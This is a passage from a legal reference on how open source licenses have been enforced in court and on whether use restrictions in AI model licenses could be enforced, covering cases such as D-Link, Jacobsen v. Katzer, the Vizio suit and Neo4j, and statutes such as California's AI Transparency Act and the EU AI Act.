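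Monitoring is easier to justify on hosted services, because the operator already receives the conversations. How much privacy users lose depends on how long the operator keeps the conversations and who reads them. If staff read a conversation only after a complaint or an automatic warning, fewer people would be exposed than with routine reading, but staff would miss misuse that triggers neither.

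The health chatbot's logs contain the symptoms of everyone who has used it. If the company gave Meta all the logs as proof of a violation, it would expose the people whom the ban on unlicensed medical practice is meant to protect. An investigator could get similar proof by visiting the website, describing an invented illness and saving the diagnosis.

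## How open source licenses have been enforced

Someone who suspects a company of breaking an open source license can often check by buying its product. A router or a television contains a copy of the software, which an outsider can examine without the maker's help. Court enforcement began with such devices in Germany in 2004, and judges there and elsewhere have since worked out what a developer can win. Most of their decisions concern missing notices and source code. Two US cases, over a computer game and a database, come closer to dealing with limits on how people use software.

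### Routers in Munich and Frankfurt

Harald Welte, a programmer in Berlin, helped lead Netfilter, the project that develops the Linux firewall. Linux is licensed under the GPL, so a company that sells a device running it must include the license text and supply or offer the source code. Many manufacturers did neither. Welte wrote to them, but most of his letters went unanswered, according to Linux Today's *Enforcement of the GNU GPL in Germany and Europe*. In other cases, the talks lasted so long that the product was off the market before the company published the code.

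Welte then went to court, and in April 2004 the District Court of Munich barred Sitecom from distributing a wireless router containing GPL code until the company complied with the license. WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany* explains the reasoning. If the GPL was valid, Sitecom had lost its rights by violating it, and if it was invalid, Sitecom had never had permission to distribute the code. Challenging the license therefore doesn't help a company that has no other permission to copy the work.

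Sitecom told Out-Law, a legal news service, that it now complied. It had refused to sign the project's declaration because it read the wording as an admission of guilt with unlimited costs. The two sides later settled. In April 2005 the same court issued an injunction against Fortinet, a maker of firewall products. WordDisk's *Gpl violations*, an encyclopedia entry, says the project accused Fortinet of using encryption to hide the GPL code.

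D-Link contested the license itself. Its network storage device ran Linux but came without the license text, the source code or a written offer to supply it, according to Linux Today's *GPL Passes Acid Test in German Court*. D-Link's lawyers wrote in February 2006 that "we do not consider the GPL as legally binding", in a letter that Welte's project translated in its press release, *gpl-violations.org project prevails in court case on GPL violation by D-Link*. The project sued in Frankfurt the next month and won. The judges confirmed that any violation of the GPL ends the right to distribute and upheld Welte's claim for the cost of pursuing D-Link, according to press reports quoted on the blog opendotdotdot. In *gpl-violations.org prevails in court case against D-Link on the GPL* (2006), Welte was pleased that the court hadn't needed to hear from kernel developers or technical experts.

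### How Welte's project found violations

Compiled software no longer contains the comments and license headers of its source code, but it usually keeps fragments of text, such as error messages and version numbers. An investigator can therefore proceed like this:

1. Buy the device, or download a firmware update from the manufacturer's website.
2. Unpack the firmware and look for a Linux kernel and other familiar programs.
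3. Search those programs for text that also appears in the open source code.
4. Check the box, manual and website for the license text and an offer of source code.
5. If the company supplies source code, try to build the program from it and compare the result with the device.

Welte had to develop some of the tools for this. The headlines in *Posts about gpl-violations* include a new package called "reveng-tools", a workshop on taking apart Linux firmware, and several complaints about companies releasing incomplete source code.

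Welte started the gpl-violations.org project in January 2004. Only a copyright owner, or someone to whom the owner has given the necessary rights, can sue for infringement, and some devices contained none of Welte's code. According to *About the gpl-violations.org project*, other Linux developers transferred their rights to the project in a "fiduciary license agreement" so that it could act in those cases too. By June 2006 the project had finished 100 cases, all of which it counted as successes.

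In June 2013 the Regional Court of Hamburg held that a seller may not rely on its supplier's assurance that source code is complete, but has to check for itself. Fantec sold a media player and offered source code for it, but participants in a compliance workshop found that the code didn't match the software on the device and lacked the firewall program. Fantec replied that its Chinese supplier had assured it that the code was complete. Fantec had promised to respect the GPL after an earlier violation, so the court ordered it to pay a contractual penalty of €5,100.

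### Conditions, promises and a model railroad

In the United States it was less clear what a developer could claim. A license term can work in two ways. A condition limits the permission, so a person who breaks it is copying without permission, which is copyright infringement. A promise, which US lawyers call a covenant, leaves the permission in place, and a person who breaks it has only breached a contract. US law treats the two differently:

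| | Broken condition | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | copyright infringement | breach of contract |
| Money | the owner's losses and the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement if the owner registered the copyright in time | the claimant's losses |
| Court order | usually a ban on further copying | occasionally an order to keep the promise |
| Possible defendants | anyone who copies without permission | people who agreed to the contract |

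Contract damages are a weak threat when the software is free, because the developer has lost no sale.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* settled how this applies to a typical open source license. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote model railroad software and published it under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the license or any description of what it had changed. A federal trial court in California refused to order the company to stop. The court reasoned that the license gave everyone broad permission, so Katzer had at most broken a contract.

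In August 2008 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed for two main reasons. The license allowed people to copy and change the files "provided that" they met its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. The court also found that a free license can protect an economic interest, because attribution brings users to a project and some of them become contributors who improve it without pay. A developer who gives software away can therefore still sue for infringement when someone breaks the license's conditions.

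Jacobsen won this point, but when the case returned to the trial court, the judge again refused him an injunction, this time because he hadn't presented enough evidence of actual harm. The parties settled in February 2010. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on copying the project's material.

A drafter can't turn every term into a condition just by writing "provided that". *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Its seller, MDY, asked a court to declare that it had not infringed copyright, and the game's maker, Blizzard, countersued. The game's terms banned such bots. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a player who used one had broken a promise and had not infringed copyright, because the ban concerned conduct in the game and had no connection to copying, changing or distributing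 it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could make any behavior it disliked into infringement by writing it into the license. (The seller still lost on a separate claim, about evading the software that Blizzard used to detect bots.)

The distinction explains why open source licenses suit copyright law so well. Their duties apply when someone copies, changes or distributes the code, which are the acts that copyright controls. A ban on certain uses, like those in many model licenses, is much less closely connected to those acts.

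Contract claims can also have value. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a developer offered a program under the GPL or a paid license. A South Korean company used the program in its word processor without complying with either license. A federal court in California let the contract claim proceed because the price of the paid license could show what the developer had lost. The parties then settled.

### What violators have paid

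Most US cases ended before a court awarded damages. The first US suits over the GPL concerned BusyBox, a set of small programs that many devices include. Monsoon Multimedia settled in about a month in 2007. It agreed to publish source code, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed amount, according to FOSS Force, and Xterasys and Verizon settled similar suits. Westinghouse Digital, which sold televisions containing BusyBox, stopped defending itself. In 2010 a federal court in New York ordered it to hand over its remaining infringing televisions and pay legal costs plus $90,000 in damages, tripled from $30,000 because the infringement was willful.

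The largest award to an open source developer in Europe came from France. Entr'Ouvert, a small software cooperative, wrote Lasso, a library that lets people log in to several services with one account, and offered it under the GPL or a paid license. The telecom company Orange built Lasso into a system for a French government website without meeting the GPL's terms. The trial court and then the Paris Court of Appeal held that Entr'Ouvert could sue only for breach of contract, a decision much like the first ruling against Jacobsen.

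France's highest civil court overturned this decision in October 2022 and allowed Entr'Ouvert to sue for infringement. It reasoned that a French contract claim doesn't provide the protections European Union law guarantees copyright owners, including ways of securing evidence and rules on damages. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered Orange to pay €500,000 for economic losses and €150,000 for moral damage. The litigation had taken more than twelve years, which few small developers could afford.

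Permissive licenses can lead to the same result. BSD-4-Clause allows closed commercial use but requires a credit to the authors, including in advertising that mentions the software's features. Jewitt and colleagues report a 2023 case about Gestionale Open, a business management program, in which the Court of Milan held that a company that breaks these terms loses the license retroactively. Its earlier commercial distribution then counts as infringement.

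### A television buyer sues Vizio

All of these claimants owned rights in the software or acted for someone who did. The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy, however, is suing the television maker Vizio as a customer. Copyright holders brought every earlier US case over version 2 of the GPL, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The Conservancy had received reports about Vizio's televisions since 2012, its staff said in the talk *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*. It bought one in 2018 and found Linux and other copyleft programs inside but no offer of source code. It wanted to build a version of the software that doesn't track what people watch. Vizio sent source code six times, and each time the Conservancy found it incomplete, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*. The Conservancy sued in October 2021 and is asking for the source code but no money.

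A buyer who owns no copyright can't sue for infringement, so the Conservancy relies on contract law. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the software's developers, made partly for the benefit of people who receive the software, and that those people may enforce it. It also argues that Vizio made a direct promise, because a menu on the television offered source code and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer.

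Vizio first moved the case to federal court, arguing that only copyright law could apply. The federal judge sent it back to state court in California because copyright law doesn't provide a right to receive source code. If the Conservancy wins, developers will be able to enforce the GPL's source code requirement as a condition of the license, and customers will be able to enforce it as a contractual promise.

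The state court's rulings have gone both ways:

- **December 4, 2025:** Judge Sandy Leal tentatively found that the employee's request had created a direct contract, which obliged Vizio to supply the code. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) points out that such rulings aren't final.
- **December 23, 2025:** The judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower question. Version 2 of the GPL doesn't require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software or to keep the device working if they do.
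- **February 17, 2026:** The judge left both of the Conservancy's arguments to a jury. The parties disagree about when the employee's request took place and who made it, and about whether the license was meant to benefit buyers.

Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* describes the last two rulings and adds that the Conservancy may find it hard to prove actual harm because its interest isn't financial. A court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

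The trial date has moved repeatedly. In January 2026 the court took the trial off the calendar because an older case needed the time (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The next date was August 10. In December 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy's case page still listed the suit as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026".

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has criticized the suit, accusing the Conservancy of trying to stretch the license to cover installation keys. In remarks that FOSS Force published, he also said he believes Vizio has fixed its behavior, "even if it apparently took this lawsuit to do so". The Conservancy disputes both points. It denies ever having argued that devices must keep working after a user modifies them, and it maintains that the source code is still incomplete.

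### Neo4j and the restriction on commercial use

*Neo4j v. PureThink* is the closest a US court has come to enforcing a use limit in an open source setting. Neo4j published the enterprise edition of its database under the AGPL. In May 2018 it added the Commons Clause to the AGPL's text, which stops people who haven't paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services for it. The combined text was no longer an open source license, since the Open Source Definition doesn't allow such a limit.

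PureThink, a consulting firm and former Neo4j partner, and its founder, John Mark Suhy, helped produce a competing version called ONgDB. They removed the Commons Clause and promoted ONgDB as a free and open source edition of Neo4j's product. They relied on section 7 of the AGPL, which allows anyone who receives a program with a notice adding a "further restriction" to the license to "remove that term".

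In May 2021 a federal court in California rejected this defense. The AGPL defines "you" as the licensee, so the court read its ban on further restrictions as applying only to people who receive the software and pass it on. The court reasoned, as quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, that a contrary reading would limit the copyright owner's exclusive right to choose its own terms. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the AGPL, disagrees and holds that section 7 exists so that users can remove this kind of added restriction, whoever added it.

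The court found that the defendants had no right to remove the clause, so their advertising was false, and ordered them to stop calling ONgDB a free and open source version of Neo4j's product. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in February 2022, but its decision doesn't set a precedent. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Bad Early Court Decision for AGPLv3 Has Not Yet Been Appealed* points out that this appeal covered only a preliminary injunction, so whether added terms could be removed was still undecided. After a trial, the lower court awarded Neo4j $597,000 in July 2024.

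The removal question then reached the Ninth Circuit, where the Conservancy filed a brief supporting users' right to delete such terms (*SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025). According to Slashdot's news summary, *An Appeals Court May Kill a GNU GPL Software License*, licensors could attach restrictions to copyleft licenses that nobody may remove if the appeals court adopts the lower court's reading. In April 2026, the Conservancy defended the same paragraph of the AGPL in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026), this time against publishers who add advertising that users can't remove.

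Neo4j's victory was only partly about enforcing a use limit. The court accepted that a copyright owner can add a commercial restriction to an open source license and that a recipient can't delete it, which helps anyone who wants to license software with restrictions. But the defendants lost because of what they removed from the license files and what they told customers. Neo4j didn't have to show that anyone had run the database for a forbidden purpose. A ban on selling is also unusually easy to police, because sellers have to advertise.

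### What the successful cases had in common

Successful claimants had a copy of the work, a defendant they could find, the right to sue, and a remedy worth having. Each was easier to get than it may appear from the court records.

Copyright owners usually got the copy they examined from a shop or a public website. Orange's system was harder to examine because it ran for a government customer, but French law lets a copyright owner ask a court to have evidence seized. The defendants were companies whose names appeared on their products. Welte brought his German cases against the firms that sold the devices there, so he didn't have to pursue a factory abroad. After the Fantec judgment, sellers could not avoid liability by blaming the factory.

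The right to sue depended on owning the code. Ownership was simple for Entr'Ouvert, which had written its own library, but harder for Linux, which has thousands of authors. The Vizio case may extend the right to anyone who buys a device. An order to stop selling a router probably frightened manufacturers more than damages did, but they could easily get the order lifted by publishing code and adding a notice. A company that had built its business on a forbidden use could not comply so easily.

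License scanners and SBOMs played little part in proving these violations. Welte's first cases predate the SPDX format, and a scanner that searches for license texts finds little in compiled firmware if the manufacturer has left them out. Investigators instead bought products, extracted text and compared files. The Conservancy now offers a tool, Use The Source, for judging whether the source code a company supplies is complete.

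Compliance tools have helped companies trying to avoid lawsuits, rather than the people who bring them. A manufacturer that scans its source code before release can find GPL components and prepare the required offer of source code in time. Under the Fantec judgment, a seller can't rely solely on a supplier's assurances. A supplier's software bill of materials (SBOM) is one such assurance, so the seller still has to compare it with what is in the device.

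### Disputes that end quietly

Most open source disputes end without a judgment, so published judgments give a poor idea of how enforcement usually goes. The law firm Proskauer made this point when the Conservancy sued Vizio. Welte's project settled more than ten cases out of court, with vendors including Siemens, Asus and Belkin, before it published its first advice for companies. It didn't announce every case, according to *gpl-violations.org publishes FAQs*.

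Armijn Hemel handled the project's routine work for more than seven years, receiving reports, checking the devices and passing on the cases that needed legal action. When Hemel retired from the project, Welte credited him with helping to bring hundreds of products into compliance, according to the project's news page *Harald Welte speaking at Black Duck Korea Open Source Conference*. Some of these corrections directly benefited users. The president of the Free Software Foundation Europe credits Welte's enforcement with making possible OpenWrt, a free operating system that lets people replace the software on their routers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*.

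## What gives a model license legal force

The developers who won these cases owned copyright in code that people had written. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that a company that publishes model weights may own nothing comparable. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, ask whether copyright covers the weights, whether the downloader has agreed to a contract, whether federal copyright law overrides that contract, and what the publisher could recover. They doubt that most use restrictions are enforceable, though some have a better chance than others.

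### Copyright in the weights

US copyright protects only what a human author has created. The US Copyright Office applied this rule to AI in 2023. Someone who types a prompt usually isn't the author of the output, because the machine determines how the prompt is carried out. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author rule in March 2025.

Henderson and Lemley extend the reasoning to weights. Developers choose the data and training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

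Compiled software is the obvious counterexample. It is also a long string of numbers meant for a machine, and US courts have protected it since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also consider some indirect routes to copyright:

- **The training data.** A publisher could call the weights a compilation of its data. But it rarely owns that data, US law has no separate database right, and scraping whatever is available takes little creativity.
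- **Memorized texts.** If a model had memorized texts that its developer wrote, the weights would contain the developer's own work. A developer that argued this would be conceding what authors allege when they sue AI companies.
- **The code that runs the model.** Copyright probably covers it, but users can switch to other software that reads the same weights.

Two European rulings from November 2025 addressed whether a model contains copies of other people's works, so neither decides whether the developer owns the weights. The Munich Regional Court decided that a model can contain a copy of song lyrics in its parameters, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The English High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026).

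Henderson and Lemley argue largely by analogy, and a court could disagree. A developer that hand-picks thousands of examples to give a model a particular style has more creative control than one that filters web pages.

### Whether the downloader agreed

Without copyright, a publisher has to rely mainly on contract, which requires agreement. US courts distinguish online terms by how the user encounters them:

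- **Clickwrap:** the user has to click to accept. Courts enforce these terms.
- **Browsewrap:** the terms are somewhere on the site, and the company claims that using the site means accepting them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, doesn't enforce these.
- **Sign-in wrap:** a notice beside a button tells the user that continuing means accepting. The Ninth Circuit places these somewhere in the middle.

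Publishers that require users to click to accept a license therefore have a strong case that it is binding, and Henderson and Lemley agree. Meta and Stability AI both require this on their official download pages. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they studied, and they report that US courts treat such terms as contracts. Their sample consists of tools that firms offer to users, not licenses for downloaded weights.

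Few open-weight models on Hugging Face require users to click to accept terms before downloading, and re-uploaded copies often lose their license. Someone who downloads an ungated copy may never have seen the terms. In 2024 a federal court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

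Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal law prevails when the two conflict. The Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can also block claims over material that copyright deliberately leaves free, such as facts. Otherwise a company could use a contract to regain control that Congress had denied it. A publisher whose weights fall outside copyright could therefore lose its contract claim too.

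Most courts ask whether the contract claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. They disagree about whether the user's agreement is enough:

| Case | What the terms restricted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, Seventh Circuit, 1996 | commercial use of a database of phone listings | The court upheld the contract because it bound only the two parties, unlike a copyright. |
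| *ML Genius v. Google*, Second Circuit, 2022 | copying song lyrics from a website | The court rejected the claim because a promise not to copy duplicated copyright. |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, federal trial court in California, 2024 | scraping and selling public posts | The court rejected the claim because the terms conflicted with the aims of copyright law. |

*ProCD* is the best precedent for a model publisher. The phone listings had no copyright, the buyer had signed nothing, and the terms limited the purpose of use. Many courts follow it. Henderson and Lemley point out that the decision never discussed whether the contract conflicted with the aims of copyright law, which was the ground of the ruling in *X Corp.*

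In that case Judge William Alsup objected that X's standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of users, would create a private copyright system without fair use. He distinguished them from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. He also wrote that copyright law doesn't displace state privacy laws, because those laws serve a different purpose.

Where a lawsuit is filed therefore matters. Meta's Llama 4 agreement specifies California law and courts. Henderson and Lemley list the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, as one that "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach, so Meta may face a less favorable court than the Seventh Circuit, which decided *ProCD*.

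### Use restrictions and bans on competing models

Copyright law is more likely to preempt some license terms than others. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that pastes social media posts into ChatGPT, without logging in, and posts the answers as disinformation. OpenAI then sues for breach of its terms. The group copied text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favors preemption. But the terms restrict the purpose of posting that text, and courts may see such a restriction as different from copyright.

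They find some support in a case that surfers brought against the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch, which had used a photograph of them to sell shirts. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because this use went well beyond republishing the picture.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor to fail first. Such a ban is much closer to a ban on copying, like the one in *ML Genius*, and it raises antitrust problems. AI companies that defend their own training on web pages as fair use would also be asking a court to stop others from doing something similar.

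The outlook for each kind of term also depends on whether copyright covers the weights:

| Term | If copyright covers the weights | If only contract law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pass the terms on | Good, because copyright controls distribution | Doubtful, because the duty resembles copyright |
| Ban on disinformation or impersonation | Probably a contract claim only, by the reasoning of the World of Warcraft case | The best chance of surviving |
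| Noncommercial limit | Good | Good under *ProCD*, doubtful in the Second Circuit |
| Ban on training competing models | Weak, because courts may call it misuse of copyright | The weakest |

A responsible-AI license needs both a ban on certain uses and a duty to pass that ban on to later recipients. In the United States, the legal theory that best supports one gives less support to the other.

### What a publisher could recover

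Contract damages are as weak a threat for a free model as for free software. A publisher might claim harm to its reputation, but that is hard to measure. The harm is easier to measure when the term that was broken has a price attached. If a company with 700 million users ignored Meta's limit, the fee for a separate license could be used to calculate damages, much as the price of a paid license was in *Artifex v. Hancom*.

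A publisher could also ask for a court order against an identified user, or write a fixed sum in damages for breach into the license. US courts enforce such sums only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss. Much larger awards are available for copyright infringement, but only if the publisher owns a copyright.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that laws against bypassing digital locks or hacking computers would help publishers against someone who removes a model's safeguards. The Copyright Office has concluded that evading guardrails, including by fine-tuning, doesn't count as bypassing a digital lock. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that a person who may lawfully use a computer system isn't hacking it merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A few scholars think a hacking claim could still succeed against a user who removes a model's trained refusals, although the publisher has already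 given that user the whole model.

Model publishers may also prefer not to sue, because a ruling that online terms bind everyone would help websites whose terms forbid AI companies from collecting training data.

The terms can still influence companies, which may comply to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, calls licensing the "threshold issue" in adopting an open-weight model.

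### Contract and competition law in other countries

Preemption in this form is a feature of US law. In 2015 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a price-comparison site that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned commercial scraping. The court held that EU database law doesn't prevent the owner of an unprotected database from limiting its use by contract, subject to national law. A publisher whose weights have no copyright could make the same argument. Its contract would still have to satisfy national rules on unfair standard terms and would bind only people who had accepted it.

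A Chinese court has protected model parameters without relying on copyright. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, trained a model on artists' hand-drawn pictures to turn users' faces into cartoon characters. A rival, Yiruike, launched a similar effect within two months. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' structure and internal data highly similar and noted that Yiruike had offered no evidence of substantial differences.

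On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law (China IP Law Update, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*). In September, the Supreme People's Court chose the ruling as one of its typical cases, which it publishes so that lower courts apply the law consistently (China IP Law Update, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*). Xu (2025), in *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition*, reads the case as establishing that the law can protect a model's structure and parameters.

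The ruling helps a developer whose competitor copies a model without permission. But an open-weight publisher has already allowed copying, and a person who uses the model for fraud usually isn't competing with the publisher. The ruling therefore supports use restrictions much less than it supports claims against a rival that passes off another developer's model as its own.

### A re-upload without the license

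Suppose a company publishes an image generator. Its license forbids sexual images of real people and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the ban on. A student clicks to accept the license, fine-tunes the model, and uploads the result with an MIT label and no other terms. A stranger downloads the student's copy and uses it to make and post fake sexual images of a real woman.

| Who sues whom | Claim | Main obstacle |
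|---|---|---|
| Publisher against student | breach of the duty to pass the terms on | possible preemption, and little provable loss |
| Publisher against student | copyright infringement | copyright may not cover the weights |
| Publisher against stranger | breach of the ban on such images | the stranger never accepted it |
| Publisher against stranger | copyright infringement | copyright may not cover the weights |
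| Woman against stranger | state laws on privacy and intimate images | finding the stranger |
| Prosecutors against stranger | the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 | finding the stranger |

The publisher has its clearest contract claim against the student, who made none of the pictures. If copyright covers the weights, the publisher can also sue the stranger, because the student had no right to offer the model under MIT. That claim would be for copying the model, so the publisher would have the same claim against someone who used the student's copy to draw landscapes.

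The woman's claims don't depend on the license. She could also try to enforce the license against the student by arguing that the ban was meant to protect people like her, much as the Software Freedom Conservancy argues that the GPL benefits television buyers. She would have to show that this was the license's purpose, and the stranger would still not be a party to it.

If the student had kept the license and required a click, the stranger would probably have a contract to answer for.

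### California's duty to keep disclosure features

A statute can support a license term directly, as the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) does for one safety condition. The act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems create, identifying the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool that detects the marker.

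If a provider licenses its system to others, the act adds these steps:

1. The provider must require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add the marker.
2. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours.
3. The licensee must then stop using the system.

The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation from a provider, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the system after its license is revoked, these officials can ask a court to order the licensee to stop. Henderson and Lemley call the scheme a "best-effort approach" because the contract term may be unenforceable. But the licensee's duty to stop comes from the act itself, so the state doesn't have to prove that the publisher owns the weights.

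The legislature amended the act in October 2025. The amendment delayed the start date from January 1, 2026, and added duties for other companies:

| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | providers | markers, detection tool, contract term and revocation |
| January 1, 2027 | platforms that offer models for download | not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the required disclosures |
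| January 1, 2027 | large social media, file-sharing, messaging and search services | detect and display origin data |
| January 1, 2028 | makers of cameras and recorders | offer a similar marker in new devices |

The first of these dates has passed (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The rule for download platforms will apply to sites like Hugging Face. It would cover the student's copy in the earlier example if the student had removed the marker and the platform knew about the removal.

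Compliance tools could check this condition better than most, since a tester can generate some images and run them through the provider's detection tool. The test wouldn't help with text, which needs no marker. Several other gaps remain:

- The provider has to act when it discovers a removal, but the act doesn't require it to look for one.
- A website can count its monthly users, but a publisher can't easily count people running downloaded weights.
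- Apache-2.0 and OpenRAIL-M grant irrevocable copyright licenses, so a provider that used either one unchanged would have trouble revoking it. Apache-2.0 also lets users remove the marker.
- Someone who gets the model from a re-upload may not count as a licensee at all.

### The EU AI Act's exemption for open source models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Under Annexes XI and XII of the act, both must include the model's license and any acceptable use policy. A company that builds on such a model can therefore ask for the policy as part of the information the provider is legally required to give it.

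Free and open source models are exempt from both duties, but their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. Providers of such models must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, a license qualifies only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Noncommercial restrictions, distribution bans and limits on the number of users disqualify a license. But licensors may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

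This is more permissive than the Open Source Definition, which rejects any ban on a field of endeavor. Applied to three licenses from earlier in this reference, the guidelines suggest the following:

- **Llama 4** fails because of the 700-million-user limit.
- **OpenRAIL-M** is uncertain. Its ban on discriminatory uses probably fits the exception, but a ban on all medical advice is harder to call proportionate.
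- **NVIDIA's October 2025 license** probably fails. Its guardrail clause limits how people may modify the model, and the Commission's exception mentions only limits on use.

A download gate can also put the exemption at risk. The Commission accepts reasonable user verification for safety, but it treats collecting personal data as a condition of access like a payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure and brings no commercial gain. A publisher that also used the contact details for marketing would not qualify.

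The guidelines don't help much with lost license terms. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The student in the earlier example almost certainly used less than that, and so would have no documentation duty under these rules.

A license term can also determine who has to comply. Suppose a publisher clearly excludes any use of its model in the European Union, and a camera maker elsewhere builds the model into a product and sells it in Munich. The Commission would treat the camera maker as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The company could not learn this from a bill of materials that recorded only the license name.

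### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures rather than AI companies to decide which uses are unacceptable. A statute binds people who never saw a license, and the public can influence what it forbids. Companies write their terms alone and have more reason to enforce a ban on competition than a ban on harassment. Some of their restrictions could also do harm. Henderson and Lemley mention blanket bans on medical diagnosis and Meta's ban on removing safeguards, which has no exception for good-faith research and which safety researchers fear breaking.

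McDuff and colleagues defend licenses as a stopgap until legislation arrives. Licenses can influence companies that read them and want to avoid disputes, but they often can't bind a third party who has an unlabeled copy.

New statutes will not make every license restriction unnecessary. The First Amendment prevents US lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation, but a private company may refuse to license its model for those uses. Henderson and Lemley accept that enforcing some narrow terms of this kind would be desirable.

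## Whether model use restrictions have been enforced

A publisher could test these legal doubts in court, but Henderson and Lemley report that no model creator had sued for money or an injunction over its terms of use. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts. The latest events they cite are from February 2025.

A single news search in December 2026 found no later lawsuit by a model publisher over a use restriction. The search didn't cover court dockets or law reports, so it could have missed a case that no journalist reported. It would also have missed disputes settled through private letters between lawyers, as many open source disputes are.

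Enforcement can also happen outside court. Model companies have complained publicly and closed accounts. Separately, a city government has sued over conduct that model licenses forbid.

### Four incidents

People break a model company's terms in different ways. Misuse is using the model for a harmful purpose that the terms forbid. Commercial violations concern credit, payment or competition. A leak is the release of weights that the developer had kept restricted. The table covers the first two:

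| Incident | Kind | Term at stake | Who raised it | What the model's owner did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites making sexual deepfakes with open image models, 2024 | misuse | bans on harassing or harming people | San Francisco's city attorney | filed no lawsuit | the city sued the site owners |
| Iranian misinformation campaign on ChatGPT, 2024 | misuse | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI | closed the accounts | the operators lost those accounts |
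| DeepSeek's R1 model, 2025 | commercial | OpenAI's ban on using outputs to build competing models | OpenAI and others | accused DeepSeek in public | no lawsuit found |
| Cursor's Composer 2 model, 2026 | commercial | duty to display the name "Kimi K2.5" | users | staff questioned Cursor in public | Cursor confirmed which model it had used |

The table omits three episodes that were not checked in the search: the takedown notices that Meta reportedly sent after its first LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta's response to 2024 reports of Chinese military-linked work on Llama, and Hugging Face's removals of models. As a result, the table includes no cases involving leaks.

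Only the deepfake and Cursor incidents involved downloadable models. The licensor spoke up in one of them, a dispute about credit and payment.

### Sexual deepfakes and the San Francisco lawsuit

Henderson and Lemley consider sexual deepfakes an ideal test case for use restrictions. The licenses of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always contain terms that rule out such images. The Stable Diffusion 2 license, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Many people have used the model to make sexual deepfakes anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit against any of them.

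In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, in *People v. Sol Ecom*. The complaint describes how people had modified open models to produce them. The city attorney sought an injunction and civil penalties under California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code.

The city had a much easier case than a licensor would have had. It didn't have to own a copyright in the model, show that the site owners had accepted a license, or prove that it had lost money. Since the claim rests on a statute, the city could have brought it against a site running a model under the MIT license. A model license could at most have been evidence that the owners knew the model's publisher had forbidden such images.

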